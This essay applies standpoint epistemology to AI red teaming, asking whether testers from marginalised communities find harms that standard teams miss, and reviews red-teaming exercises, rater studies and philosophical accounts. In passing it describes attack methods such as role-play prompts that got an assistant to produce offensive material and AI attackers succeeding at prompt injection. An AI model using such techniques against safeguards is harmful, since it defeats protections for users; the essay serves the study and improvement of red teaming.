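# Epistemic privilege in AI red teaming: whether testers from marginalised communities find harms that others miss

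## What red teams do and what standpoint theory claims

Red teaming means probing an AI system for harmful behaviour so that its developers can fix it. The practice came to AI from the military and computer security, where a "red team" plays the opponent and looks for weak points in a plan or network. Standpoint theory comes from philosophy and social theory. Its central claim is that people in marginalised social positions can know some things about society, particularly about social harm, better than people in dominant positions do.

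One proposal applies standpoint theory to red teaming by recruiting testers from marginalised communities, on the grounds that they will find harms that other testers miss. The alternative is a standard red team, recruited without regard to group membership and so drawn mostly from dominant groups. Choosing between them requires both philosophy, about who knows what and why, and evidence about who finds what. In both, social location means a person's position in relations of power such as race, gender, class, disability or caste.

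### The four steps of an exercise

Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues, in *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest*, drew on 26 interviews and on observation at three public events to describe how most exercises run. Organisers gather a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to identify or elicit undesirable behaviour, and analyse the evidence so as to reduce the misbehaviour. That is a fair account of the organiser's job. For deciding who should test, "identify or elicit" is too coarse, because a person may be poor at provoking a model and very good at seeing that its answer is an insult. A more useful division is this:

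1. Choosing what to test: deciding which harms, groups and situations the exercise covers.
2. Elicitation: getting the model to produce a harmful output.
3. Recognition: seeing that an output is harmful once it is there.
4. Reporting for repair: passing on the failure in a form that developers can act on.

An early exercise at the AI company Anthropic contains all four. Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, told testers to "make the AI behave badly", gave them a short list of example topics and let them choose their own targets. The testers then held conversations with an AI assistant, mostly of one to four turns, and produced 38,961 attacks. At each turn they saw two possible replies and picked the more harmful one. The researchers did not define "harmful", so the testers had to recognise harm using their own judgement. The researchers handled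 repair afterwards by using these choices to train a model that scores replies for harmlessness, then using the scores to select safer replies or train a model to produce them.

No tester asked for a malicious program, although the models had been trained partly on Python code. In informal tests, Anthropic's staff got the assistant to produce offensive material by asking it to play a malevolent character, a type of attack missing from the crowdworkers' data. Three reviewers reread each of 1,000 transcripts, and their ratings of how well the attack had worked agreed only weakly with one another and with the original tester's. Fleiss's kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.32 on a five-point scale and 0.49 on a simple split between success and failure.

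Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 exercises and methods, 38 manual and 190 automated, and concluded that the instructions limit which harms an exercise can find. They also ran 22,500 simulated attacks in which only the instructions varied. Instructions with examples of harm were associated with more successful attacks, and instructions with explicit definitions of harm with fewer. The attackers were language models, so the size of these effects may not carry over to people, but instructions also limit what human testers can find. For example, a tester who knows every insult used against her caste will have little occasion to use that knowledge if her instructions are to elicit bomb recipes.

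Schwartz, Chowdhury and colleagues propose in *Reality Check* (2025) that affected people help define the problem and its context before any attack begins. Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA) did something close to this in a 2024 exercise on cultural bias across nine Asia-Pacific countries. According to IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge Evaluation Report* (2025), the testers first met in online workshops to name the main bias concerns in their own countries. The organisers started with a list based on an existing bias benchmark, to which the Indian participants added caste and the South Koreans added physical appearance.

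### Three types of harm

The harms at issue fall into three types. The boundaries are not always sharp, and one output can belong to more than one.

Representational harm occurs when a system demeans a group, stereotypes it or erases it. IMDA found that asking which South Korean province has the prettiest people drew a biased answer, even though the question sounds like a compliment.

Allocative harm is an unequal decision about something people need or want, such as a job, a loan or a flat. A hiring tool would cause it by scoring the same CV lower when the applicant's name suggests a minority background.

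Unequal quality of service means a system works less well for some groups than for others. For example, safeguards might block a harmful answer in English but let it through in Thai. In the in-person part of the Singapore exercise, 69.4% of the successful attacks used regional languages and 30.6% used English. IMDA took this as a sign that safeguards are weaker outside English, but acknowledged that the testers' command of each language influenced the split.

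### Who has done the testing

Ganguli and colleagues published an unusually full account of their testers, who were 324 US crowdworkers. Of these, 307 came from Amazon's Mechanical Turk and 17 from Upwork, both online marketplaces for paid tasks. Among the 115 who answered a demographic survey, 94 identified as white, 10 as Black, 3 as Asian and 1 as Hispanic. Sixty were women and 54 were men. Twenty described themselves as gay, lesbian, bisexual or questioning, and 106 reported no disability. About two thirds had a college degree, compared with 32.9% in the census. The usual description of a standard red team thus fits this one on race, education and disability, but not on gender.

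The figures support few other conclusions. Nearly two thirds of the team did not answer the survey. Some 50 people wrote about 80% of the attacks, and because the researchers collected the data anonymously, they could not examine whether testers from different groups attacked differently or with more success. The team, even if mostly white, did look for representational harm. When reviewers sorted a sample of 1,000 attacks by topic, "discrimination and injustice" and "hate speech and offensive language" were among the five most common labels. But nobody knows what the testers overlooked, or what they saw and took to be harmless.

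Developers now tend to describe their testing in terms of skill and method. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), an Anthropic paper on a defence against misuse, groups the 405 people the company invited to attack it by experience, from newcomers to full-time bug-bounty hunters, who earn money by reporting security flaws. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) covers attacks by AI models, attackers derived from internal red-teaming exercises, and an evaluation with the outside firm Gray Swan. Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 5 lists external red teaming under prompt injection, the planting of hostile instructions in material that a model reads. It covers bias under a separate heading, where the tests include a benchmark of set questions.

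Automation has also changed what human testers are for. In OpenAI's *GPT‑Red* (2026), an AI attacker succeeded in 84% of prompt-injection scenarios, compared with 13% for human red teamers. This makes it hard to justify recruiting particular people for their skill at this kind of attack.

Public exercises and academic projects disclose somewhat more about their participants, though seldom what a standpoint theorist would ask for. IMDA reported 54 in-person participants from nine countries, with expertise in fields such as linguistics, sociology and cultural studies, and 308 online participants from seven. Country and profession are poor guides to social location. For example, an Indian sociologist who raises caste as a concern may not belong to an oppressed caste. IMDA's *Singapore AI Safety Red Teaming Challenge* (2026) records that the follow-up exercise had over 80 participants from 14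 Asian countries, but tested for data leakage instead of bias. *RedVox* (2026), a study of safety and fairness in speech models, gives participants' gender and native language. Nine of the ten German-language participants were men, six of the eight French-language participants were women, and 13 of the 18 who worked in English were not native speakers.

An exercise can also recruit widely but set tasks that make little use of testers' different backgrounds. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes a US exercise that was open to every adult resident and enrolled 457. The testers tried to make a meal planner give harmful food advice, a travel adviser make mistakes and a film guide reveal spoilers. These scenarios gave them little chance to use any knowledge they had of racism or disability.

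Interview studies give some indication of who does red teaming. The practitioners in *Red Teaming LLMs as Socio-Technical Practice* (2026) came from eight countries, and all had a background in computer science. The 17 participants in *Organization Matters* (2025), who worked in or close to red teaming in China, were aged 20 to 35, and two were women. These samples include only people who agreed to be interviewed, so they don't show the makeup of any actual team. They are consistent with the complaint, which Kennedy and colleagues set out to address, that in-house teams are not diverse enough to cover the range of possible harms. *STAR* (2024), an experiment, responded to such concerns by having members of the group under attack judge the outputs.

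### Where standpoint theory comes from

Singh and colleagues note that the older military and security practice of red teaming relies on outsider and contrarian thinking to question routines that insiders take for granted. Standpoint theory goes further and gives a reason to expect people with less power to notice particular things.

Standpoint theory goes back to Karl Marx, who held that material conditions shape what people think, and that a ruling class's ideas make arrangements that serve it look natural. The Hungarian philosopher Georg Lukács developed this in *History and Class Consciousness* (1923). He argued that workers could come to understand capitalism as a whole because they experience its central feature directly when they sell their own labour as a commodity. He distinguished this possible understanding from what workers actually think at a given moment.

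Nancy Hartsock, an American political theorist, applied the argument to gender in her 1983 essay "The Feminist Standpoint". Women did most of the cooking, cleaning and childcare, often on top of paid work, and she argued that through this domestic labour they saw a side of social life that men could depend on without noticing. In her view, an oppressed group has to struggle for this insight through analysis and political work. Standpoint theorists therefore distinguish a social location, which a person simply has, from a standpoint, which is a critical understanding of how power shapes what people know.

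The idea in standpoint theory most relevant to red teaming is the "outsider within", which the sociologist Patricia Hill Collins described in a 1986 article. Her example was Black women employed as domestic workers in white households, who observed how the families lived and justified themselves but never belonged to them. Collins saw Black women in academic sociology in a similar position, because they had learned the discipline's assumptions and could also see where those assumptions failed to match Black women's lives. A tester whom a technology company hires for her knowledge of a marginalised community would be in much the same position, working inside the company without fully belonging to it.

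Sandra Harding, a philosopher of science, turned these ideas into advice about method in *Whose Science? Whose Knowledge?* (1991) and in a 1992 essay on what she called "strong objectivity". Research communities are bad at catching assumptions that all their members share, though they are good at catching errors on which members differ. Harding proposed starting inquiry from the lives of marginalised people, which raise questions that nobody in the dominant group has had reason to ask. She also wanted researchers to examine their own social position as critically as the evidence. She argued that members of dominant groups can learn to start from those lives too. If she is right, a company might gain some of the benefit without changing whom it recruits.

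All these versions rest on the situated knowledge thesis, according to which what people know, and what they are in a position to find out, depends partly on their social location. A wheelchair user knows which of a city's stations have working lifts, because her day depends on it. Few would dispute this, but it means only that knowledge differs between social locations, not that it is better in some than in others. According to the privilege thesis, the more accurate knowledge on some matters is available from marginalised locations. Philosophers defend competing versions of this second thesis.

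### The argument for recruiting marginalised testers

None of these theorists was writing about software testing. Someone who cites them in support of a recruitment policy relies on a further argument, which runs roughly as follows:

1. People in marginalised social locations know more about certain harms than people in dominant ones.
2. Standard red teams lack that knowledge.
3. So recruiting testers from marginalised communities will surface harms that red teams now miss.

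Premise 1 applies the privilege thesis to AI. To test it, the organiser of a red team must decide which version of the thesis to rely on and which harms to test. A version in which every member of a group has better knowledge needs much more evidence than one in which only those who have worked for that knowledge have it. Either version may be true for slurs but not for biased credit scores.

Decisions about whom to recruit and how to mix them test premise 2. The published demographics support it only indirectly, because they count people and the premise is about knowledge. A team with no disabled members might have learned a good deal from disabled advisers, and one with several might have picked people who have never thought much about how other disabled people live.

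Even if both premises are true, the conclusion does not follow from them alone. The new testers must be assigned to elicitation or recognition tasks where their knowledge makes a difference. Someone must also believe them when they call an output harmful and a colleague disagrees, so the rule for settling disagreements matters. And an extra tester of any kind may find something new, as Anthropic's staff did with their role-playing attacks, probably more because they knew the model than because of their social location. The direct test of the conclusion is therefore to give a standard team the same time and the same model as the recruited testers, and count the confirmed failures that only the recruited testers found.

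## Which version of the privilege claim a recruiter needs

The claim that marginalised people know more about certain harms has at least five versions, and whom a recruiter should hire depends on which one they accept. Suppose a company wants to test a chatbot for output that shows contempt for disabled people. It could hire any disabled person who applies, or only those who have spent time thinking and organising around disability. It could also hire a non-disabled researcher with twenty years in the field. Philosophers disagree about which of these people would know most, and about whether the researcher could ever know as much as the disabled testers.

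### Five claims and the hires they imply

According to the automatic privilege thesis, belonging to a marginalised group is enough to make a person know more, or know better, about that group's oppression. A recruiter who believed this would need to ask applicants only about their demographics. Tilton (2024), in *That's Above My Paygrade*, points out that standpoint theorists widely reject the thesis, though people often mistake it for standpoint theory. The thesis does not explain how membership would produce the knowledge, and it cannot account for people who sincerely accept an ideology that oppresses them.

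Toole (2023), in *Standpoint Epistemology and Epistemic Peerhood*, separates two claims that the literature tends to conflate. One of them, the epistemic advantage thesis, is about social locations. To define it, she borrows the idea of an epistemic peer, someone as likely as you are to be right about a question, from philosophers' work on disagreement. In her example, two friends always split the restaurant bill in their heads and have been right equally often. One evening one gets $43 and the other $45. If they are peers, neither has an obvious claim to be right. But if one has drunk too much wine, the other reasons better, and if one guessed without looking at the bill, the other has more evidence. Toole calls people epistemically advantaged on a question when they have either more relevant evidence or more competence in using it. She argues that marginalised people tend to have both on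 the question of how their own oppression works.

More evidence and greater competence would help at different points of a red-teaming exercise. A tester who has come across dozens of caste insults has more evidence, which helps her choose what to test and elicit harmful outputs. A tester who spots an insult that a colleague missed in the same transcript is showing greater competence, which helps her recognise harmful outputs.

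Toole's other claim, the epistemic privilege thesis, is about standpoints. It rests on the achievement thesis, Hartsock's point that people have to work for a standpoint. They do this through consciousness-raising, in which they meet in groups, compare their experiences, notice what these have in common and critically examine what produces the pattern. Toole likens this to medical training, through which a doctor learns to see high blood pressure where a patient sees only a flushed face and a racing heart. She concludes that consciousness-raising is both necessary and sufficient for epistemic privilege, and that marginalisation is neither. A man who has done this work can therefore occupy a feminist standpoint, and being a woman is not enough to occupy one.

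The recruiter would then look for a certain history of study or activism, whatever the applicant's background. Toole admits it is hard to say who has achieved a standpoint. Her clearest example is the Combahee River Collective, a group of Black lesbian feminists whose 1977 statement set out what the white-led feminist movement and the male-dominated Black nationalist movement had overlooked. Few applicants for a week of testing will have a record like that.

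Lidal Dror defends a more modest view in the 2023 article "Is There an Epistemic Advantage to Being Oppressed?". He accepts that oppressed people tend to know more about their oppression, but says this is because they have more relevant evidence and stronger motives to understand it. Other people could acquire both. Walter and Mossner (2026), who disagree with him, describe his main thought experiment in *Standpoint Epistemology and the Value of Emotions*. Jane, a white activist, knows every fact about anti-Black racism in the United States that a person can learn without being Black, but she does not know how it feels. Dror denies that this makes her worse at understanding how racism works.

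Dror allows one exception, for claims whose truth depends partly on how people feel. Vanello (2025) explains in *Being Wronged and Understanding Moral Wrongness* that Dror calls this the "negative affect advantage", meaning that the person on the receiving end is better placed to know whether something hurts. Dror considers such claims a small minority of what there is to know about oppression. They may be a larger share in red teaming, because testers spend much of their time deciding whether an answer is demeaning, and that depends partly on how the people it targets feel about it.

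The strongest claim about outsiders is what Tilton calls the strong epistemic disadvantage thesis. She reconstructs it as an argument:

1. Only people in a marginalised social position can achieve the corresponding standpoint.
2. People without that standpoint face strong, substantive limits on what they can know.
3. So socially dominant people face strong, substantive limits on what they can know.

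"Strong" means they cannot escape the limits, and "substantive" means they miss important things. Tilton finds support for the first premise in Patricia Hill Collins, who describes the angle of vision that arises from Black women's shared experiences as unavailable to others, and in the philosopher Sharon Crasnow, who calls marginalisation necessary but not sufficient. Tilton herself rejects the premise, and with it the conclusion.

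| Version | Whom to recruit if it is true | What a comparison with a standard team should show |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic privilege | Any member of the affected group | Every member knows more than outsiders about harms to the group |
| Epistemic advantage of locations (Toole) | People who live with the harm | Members do better on average, with exceptions |
| Epistemic privilege of standpoints (Toole) | Anyone who has done the consciousness-raising | Outsiders who have done the work beat members who have not |
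| Contingent advantage (Dror) | Members, or outsiders with equal evidence and motive | The gap closes as outsiders learn, except over what hurts |
| Strong disadvantage (rejected by Tilton) | Only members who have achieved the standpoint | No amount of training closes the gap |

Toole's advantage thesis and Dror's view differ less than they seem to. Toole says that marginalisation is necessary for epistemic advantage, but her definition makes this hard to maintain. If having more evidence or more competence is enough for an advantage, a well-informed outsider can have one, and she grants that anyone who occupies a marginalised standpoint does. In her conclusion, she makes the more careful claim that marginalisation is necessary only for some of the advantages.

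### How a marginalised location could help a tester

The simplest source of epistemic privilege is having more evidence. Just as a wheelchair user knows which lifts work, the targets of bigotry see more of it than bystanders do, an example Tilton takes from the philosopher Quill Kukla. Only part of this carries over to a chatbot, because it gives much the same answer to anyone who types the same prompt. A tester's past experience helps her choose which prompts to try. She may also get different answers by writing as she normally does, in a dialect or with details of her life that a colleague would not think to include.

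The second source Dror names is motive. People whose safety or livelihood depends on reading a more powerful group correctly have good reason to study it. A standard team has less at stake, though a fee or bonus can supply some of the missing motive. A few testers in Anthropic's early exercise were prolific, which suggests that willingness to persist also varies a great deal, for reasons that may have nothing to do with social location.

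Toole adds habits of attention, which Kukla calls "second natures". Someone who keeps meeting a pattern comes to notice it without trying, as a mechanic hears a faulty engine. Toole expects the habit to be specific to the kind of oppression that formed it, so a person used to facing sexism will tend to notice more sexism. This is a reason to match testers to the harm under test, and not to expect a gay tester to be especially good at finding contempt for disabled people.

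Marginalised people also have to anticipate how others see them. The sociologist W. E. B. Du Bois called this "double consciousness" in 1903, writing about Black Americans. It could help with elicitation, because a tester who knows how a stereotype looks both to its targets and to the people who hold it can guess its wording in prejudiced text and steer a conversation towards it.

Members of a marginalised community can also notice more because they share concepts that outsiders may lack. Toole's example is colorism, prejudice in favour of lighter skin among people of the same race. Someone with the concept notices that light-skinned Black actresses appear on magazine covers more often than dark-skinned ones, while someone without it may see only that the magazine features Black actresses. Similarly, an image generator asked for portraits of beautiful Black women might return twenty light-skinned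 faces, and a tester checking only for race would pass them all.

Having an experience does not give someone the concept for it, however. Vanello retells the story of Carmita Wood, who left her job at Cornell University after an eminent academic repeatedly molested her. When she applied for unemployment benefit, an investigator asked why she had left. Wood had no name for what had happened, gave "personal" reasons and lost her claim. The term "sexual harassment" came out of women's groups in the 1970s, where women compared experiences like hers. A tester in Wood's position might feel that an output was wrong but be unable to write a report that a developer could use.

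### Emotion as a guide to harm

Walter and Mossner think that all these accounts leave out feeling. They start from what the philosopher Alison Jaggar called "outlaw emotions", which conflict with what a person believes she ought to feel. For example, a woman who receives a sexist compliment may believe she should be flattered but feel uneasy. Her unease is evidence that something is wrong, and she may feel it before she can say what.

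On a weak reading, emotion only makes it easier to notice facts that other people could work out by reasoning. Walter and Mossner defend a strong reading, on which some knowledge of oppression is available only to those who have felt it. Their argument is about what it takes to grasp a concept such as sexual harassment. A person who grasps it can recognise new cases, even though the cases have no outward features in common and the same remark can be a flirtation in one setting and an intrusion in another. An outsider who has learned from other people's reports has a checklist of things like groping, catcalling and standing too close. If he hears a man tell a woman that she should smile more often, the checklist does not cover it, and adding it will not settle the next case. Someone who has lived with such treatment, they argue, sees the whole pattern at once.

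Guidelines for people who rate AI outputs are checklists of this sort, while red teaming is supposed to find failures that nobody has listed yet. If Walter and Mossner are right, outsiders working from guidelines should do fairly well on familiar insults and badly on new ones. An experiment could test this prediction, but Walter and Mossner rely on examples and arguments from the philosophy of emotion.

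The argument has two weak points as a guide to hiring. First, many of the cues in its examples are physical, such as a charged silence or a flicker of discomfort in a woman's gestures, but a tester reading a chatbot transcript has only the words and her own reaction to them. Second, even if a checklist is never complete, outsiders may still be able to learn to go beyond it. Psychiatrists learn to recognise forms of depression that no manual lists, and most do so without having been depressed.

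Vanello makes a narrower case for first-hand experience. Someone who has suffered a wrong has to fit it into her life story, and this painful process gives her an understanding of the wrong that others can only approach. Vanello does not claim that this understanding makes her superior overall, and concedes that outsiders can learn to identify subtle forms of oppression. For a red team, the argument better supports asking affected people how serious a harm is than relying on them alone to detect it.

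### Why an ignored group can end up better informed

The advantage discussed so far comes from what marginalised people live through, but it can also come from how the dominant group treats what they say. Wu (2023) shows this in the dissertation *Those Who Know Better*, using a computer simulation in which the two groups have the same abilities and face the same problem. The dissertation's first chapter appeared as an article in 2022.

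The simulated people, or agents, choose repeatedly between two options. They all know that option A succeeds half the time. Option B is slightly better, but the agents know only that it is either slightly better or slightly worse. Wu's examples are doctors comparing an established drug with a new one and a consultant weighing two explanations of a hiring decision. Two methods of probing a chatbot for prejudice, one familiar and one new, would fit equally well.

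Each agent starts with a random degree of confidence, between 0 and 1, that B is better. A round then goes like this:

1. Agents whose confidence is above 0.5 try B, and the rest try A.
2. All agents share their results with the agents to whom they have a connection. In the basic model that means everyone.
3. Marginalised agents revise their confidence using all the results. Dominant agents use only the results from their own group and ignore the others.

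Agents revise by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence. Suppose that B's success rate must be either 0.6 or 0.4. An agent with confidence 0.7 who tries B once and succeeds moves to

(0.6 × 0.7) / (0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 0.3) ≈ 0.78.

A failure would take the same agent down to about 0.61, and three failures in a row to about 0.41, at which point she gives up on B. She learns nothing from trying A, because she already knows how often it works. So if bad luck makes everyone drop B, nobody will ever discover the mistake.

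The simulation can settle in three ways: everyone concludes that B is better, everyone abandons B, or the marginalised group learns that B is better while the dominant group abandons it and ignores all the evidence in its favour. The opposite split cannot last, because the marginalised agents would keep hearing about the dominant group's results with B.

Wu ran 10,000 simulations for each combination of settings, with between 3 and 18 agents. In the basic model, the marginalised group reached the truth more often and faster than the dominant group, and chose the better option more often along the way. Much of this is unsurprising, since the marginalised group used more evidence. But except when the problem was very easy, its members also reached the truth more often than agents in a community where everyone listened to everyone, even though those agents had just as much evidence.

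This happens because a community that shares everything soon abandons B if early results happen to be poor. With the figures above, an agent drops B if she and two of her neighbours each fail just once in the same round. Dominant agents in Wu's model use fewer results, so bad luck takes longer to put them all off. Some of them keep trying B, and the marginalised agents, who are still listening, can learn from their later successes. But using fewer results also means that the dominant group, and the population as a whole, reach the truth less often than a community in which everyone listens.

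Having more evidence does not fully explain the marginalised group's advantage. In a variation where agents mostly had connections within their own group, the marginalised group still reached the truth more often even when its members had no more connections than dominant agents, though it was then generally slower. In another variation, dominant agents discounted the marginalised group's results without ignoring them entirely. Both groups then always ended with the same belief, but the marginalised group reached it sooner. Its lead shrank as the discounting weakened, and with no discounting the two groups do not differ.

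An advantage that comes from being ignored should therefore shrink once people start to listen. Suppose Black testers report that a chatbot keeps complimenting Black professionals on how articulate they are, and the developer adds the example to its guidelines. In the next exercise the standard team will look for it too, so the Black testers will find fewer failures that the standard team misses. A manager who saw the falling count might conclude that recruiting them had stopped working, when in fact the company had learned from their reports. The count need not fall to zero, because insults change and testers keep gaining experience outside the exercise. Wu's mechanism explains only the part of the advantage that comes from one-sided listening.

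The mechanism also requires that the ignored group can learn from the group that ignores it. Wu notes in *Cognitive Science of Philosophy Symposium* that people completely shut out of an intellectual community may gain no advantage. Kevin Zollman, whose earlier network models she adapted, gives the example there of a group without access to education. Outside testers who learn nothing of a developer's earlier findings are in a similar position. Employees who have read everyone else's reports, but whose own warnings the company has overlooked for years, fit the model much better.

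Nothing in the simulation is specific to oppression, either. Its marginalised agents do better on whatever question both groups are studying. The simulation shows one way a group could come to know more, but it gives no particular reason to assign testers to harms against their own group.

### What oppression can take away

José Medina gave an influential account of how social position shapes intellectual character in a 2013 book. He argued that privileged people are prone to arrogance, laziness and closed-mindedness, because others treat them as authorities and there is much they never need to find out. Oppressed people, in his view, tend to be humble, curious and open-minded, because they have to watch for threats and learn things nobody will teach them. If this account were complete, a recruiter could expect better habits of inquiry from marginalised applicants.

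Engelstad (2025), in *Epistemic Hopelessness and Other Vices of Oppression*, replies that oppression produces vices as well. Some of the evidence comes from the psychologist John Jost, who found that 40 or 50% of members of disadvantaged groups, and sometimes more, show implicit bias against their own group. Poor people, for example, implicitly rate rich people more favourably than poor people. This rules out the claim that belonging to a marginalised group automatically gives a person epistemic privilege. It is weaker evidence against a claim about averages, because testing that would also require knowing how common the same biases are among dominant groups. And a person who is slightly quicker to associate wealth with good qualities may still recognise contempt for the poor when she reads it.

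Giving applicants a bias test wouldn't help either. Engelstad draws on the philosopher Jules Holroyd, who notes that an individual's score often changes from one study to the next, even though the level of bias across a group stays fairly steady.

Engelstad's explanations bear more directly on testing. People struggling to get through the day may have no energy left to question the way things are. Someone constantly treated as inferior may defer too readily to people who seem more authoritative. Self-blame can be comforting because it is less frightening than believing that one could be attacked at any time. The gravest vice is "epistemic hopelessness", Engelstad's term for the sense that there is no point in trying to understand a world that never responds. A tester in that state might recognise an insulting answer but not report it, because in her experience nobody acts on such reports.

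These cases show a gap in Toole's definition of epistemic advantage, which requires only more evidence or more competence. A person may have a great deal of evidence about her own mistreatment but draw the wrong conclusion because she has absorbed the excuses for it. She would count as advantaged even though she is less likely to be right. Toole's answer is consciousness-raising, which is meant to free people from such distortions.

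Engelstad reaches a similar conclusion, that oppressed people can reliably draw on Medina's virtues only by working together. In a group, peers confirm one another's experiences, can challenge an authority more safely than one person could, and can divide the work of finding out what is going on. Such groups can also fail, for example by making their members overconfident. But if Engelstad is right, hiring one person from a community and having her work without peers is a poor way to learn what her community knows.

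### Whether outsiders can learn to see it

Tilton answers the strong disadvantage thesis by comparing two white feminists. Susan Brownmiller made an important point in 1975 when she argued that rape was a means of social control and not just random violence. But she also drew on the racist myth that Black men are especially likely to rape, as the Black activist and scholar Angela Davis pointed out. Gerda Lerner had already criticised that myth in 1972 and explained how it went together with slurs against Black women. Being white made Brownmiller's mistake more likely, but it cannot have made it inevitable, because Lerner was white too.

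One clear counterexample is enough to refute a claim that something is impossible, but it is little evidence of how often outsiders succeed. Lerner also did not find the connection alone. She credited Black women with having seen it very clearly themselves. Walter and Mossner stress this kind of dependence. They argue that Jane could in principle work out mathematics for herself if mathematicians stopped talking to her, but that if Black people stopped telling her about racism, she would have no way of recognising forms of it she had not yet heard about. Dror would reply that once people have said what hurt them, their feelings become evidence that everyone can use. On either view, the outsiders on a red team need first-hand reports, and one way to get these is to recruit some of the people who can give them.

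Tilton also worries that the strong disadvantage thesis gives people who accept it an excuse not to learn. A developer could leave every question about race to its Black testers and later say in its defence that nobody else could have known. Walter and Mossner answer that an inconvenient claim may still be true, and that even on their view members of dominant groups can learn a great deal and are to blame if they do not try.

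Cassandra Pinnick and Susan Hekman raised an older objection to standpoint theory as a whole. They criticised the idea that marginalised people have privileged access to evidence, because on a common view evidence must be open to everyone, and what only one group can see looks more like private conviction. Toole replies that anyone willing to do the work can reach a standpoint, so the evidence is public even if some people are much more likely to come across it.

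This reply works well for red teaming, because a finding normally consists of a prompt and an output that anyone can inspect and try to reproduce. A tester's colleagues can run her prompt without the years of experience she may have needed to think of it. The objection still applies when a tester says that an output is harmful but cannot explain why to anyone outside her group. The strong affective view implies that this will sometimes happen. How far colleagues should then defer to her is a separate question from whether to hire her.

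### The version to rely on

A recruiter needs a true claim that gives her a reason to look for testers specifically in marginalised communities. Automatic privilege would give her such a reason, but it is false, because some people absorb prejudice against their own group. The strong disadvantage thesis would also give her one, but people like Lerner are counterexamples to it. Toole's thesis about standpoints is much more plausible, since people presumably learn something from years of study and discussion. By itself, though, it is a reason to recruit people from any community who have done that work.

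The contingent version meets both conditions. It holds that people in a marginalised social location tend to know more about harms to their own group, and that outsiders could in principle learn as much but usually do not. This is Dror's view, and it is also Toole's epistemic advantage thesis without the claim that only marginalised people can have the advantage. The possibility that outsiders could catch up matters little to a recruiter with a budget and a deadline, because, as Dror himself accepts, doing so may take a privileged person a great deal of time and labour. Tilton doubts that most dominant people can feasibly achieve a marginalised standpoint, and Walter and Mossner conclude that the strong and weak views hardly differ in practice. Hiring someone who already has the knowledge will often be cheaper.

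If testers from marginalised communities merely tend to find harms that others miss, that is enough to justify using social location as a rough guide. *Zetetic standpoint epistemology*, an essay on a Cardiff University blog, accepts it as a proxy for sources of advantage that nobody can observe directly. Once the recruiter can observe them, through a trial task or an applicant's past work, social location should carry less weight. This is especially important because, as the philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò has warned, the members of a group whom institutions can most easily reach are often its elite.

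The contingent version also limits what a company can promise. The company can expect recruited testers to find more harms to their own groups on average, but individual results will overlap considerably with those of other testers, and recruited testers may miss some things because of their own standpoint. Dror's exception gives them a stronger claim to know whether an output hurts. If well-briefed outsiders found just as much in the same time, recruitment would have no advantage for that type of harm, and the money would be better spent on the briefing.

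## Which harms lived experience can and cannot reveal

A blind tester may notice at once that a chatbot's story about a blind woman treats making coffee as a triumph. But if a bank's software gives the tester a credit score that is forty points too low, she has no way of noticing the error. Both are harms to blind people, so an organiser who recruits testers to find harms to their own group still has to work out which ones they are likely to find.

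### A test for suitable harms

Three questions help to sort them:

1. Does the harm show in a single output? Testers usually work through one conversation or image at a time, so they can easily miss a harm that consists of a difference between many cases.
2. Has the group met the harm before? Extra evidence and habits of attention both come from past encounters, and a group has neither for something entirely new.
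3. Does recognising the harm take knowledge that outsiders rarely have? If not, a standard team will find it too.

Lived experience is most useful when the answer to all three questions is yes. If any answer is no, another method or a different tester will probably do as well or better, though that does not make the harm less serious.

*DisaBench* (Kim, Tanase and Mallon, 2026), a Microsoft study of how language models treat disabled users, gives the example of a user who feels unsafe leaving home and asks for a list of everything that could go wrong. The model supplies a thorough one. That single answer contains the harm. People with agoraphobia may well have met this harm before, for instance when relatives kept going over the dangers with them. Someone without the condition may see only a complete and helpful reply.

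In the other example, a model tells a blind user to touch a hot pan to check whether an egg is done. Anyone can tell that this is dangerous, but few sighted testers would think to ask a chatbot how to fry an egg without seeing it, so lived experience still helps in choosing what to test. For harms like this, a few blind advisers could suggest the prompts and anybody could judge the answers.

### Subtle contempt for disabled people

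Much of the research on what affected people notice in AI output concerns disability. *When Disability Disclosure Travels* (2026) reports that in 2023 Gadiraju and colleagues showed language models' output to focus groups of disabled people, who found it subtly offensive and reductive. The study had no comparison group of non-disabled people, so it could not show that others would have missed the problem.

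Kim and colleagues ran hands-on red teaming and five online workshops, which over 100 disabled people attended. From these they developed twelve categories of harm, including pity, erasure and advice to hide a disability. Disabled contributors could veto any category they did not find meaningful. The team then put 175 prompts to three language models. Four people with lived experience of disability labelled the 525 answers as harmful or safe, with two people labelling each answer and a fifth person settling disagreements. By this count, 23.6% of the answers were harmful. OpenAI's moderation tool caught only 1% of the harmful answers, and a separate hate-speech detector caught 2%.

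Automatic filters of this kind clearly miss most of what disabled people object to. The evidence that non-disabled testers miss these harms is much weaker. Kim and colleagues report that the fifth person, a red teamer without lived experience of disability, flagged fewer subtle harms than labellers whose own experience matched the harm. But this person judged only the 143 answers on which the labellers had split. Half of the original labels on those answers were "harmful", and the fifth person called 57 of the answers (40%) harmful. One person's verdicts on the most disputed answers are little evidence of what a non-disabled team would overlook.

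Phutane, Seelam and Vashistha (2024), in *Cold, Calculated, and Condescending*, asked 130 disabled and 60 non-disabled people to rate social media comments for ableism, meaning prejudice against disabled people, on a ten-point scale. Disabled raters gave the ableist comments an average score of 7.15, while non-disabled raters gave them 6.19. The two groups' averages for comments that were not ableist were almost identical, at 2.23 and 2.25, so the disabled raters were not simply harsher about everything.

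The gap is real but modest, at about one point with standard deviations of 2.0 and 2.4. It is also a gap in severity, since an average of 6.19 suggests that non-disabled people usually saw something wrong but thought it milder. The researchers built the collection largely by searching for posts in which disabled people had called out ableism, so it favours harms that disabled people had already noticed. The comments came from people, not AI models, although a chatbot could produce many of them.

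The study also compared people with AI models, which did worst on prejudice that sounded kind. Disabled raters gave "You should consider it a gift, autism makes you smart" 9.67 for toxicity, while GPT-4 gave it 3.80. *Shiny Stories, Hidden Struggles* (2026), a study of how language models portray disabled people, also warns that text full of positive words can contain hidden bias. But when Phutane and colleagues asked the models about ableism specifically, three of the four gave the ableist comments higher average scores than the disabled raters did. Some of this difference came from overrating ableism. Two models gave an ableism score of 6 or more to a comment explaining that a word is a slur, while disabled people gave it 1.33.

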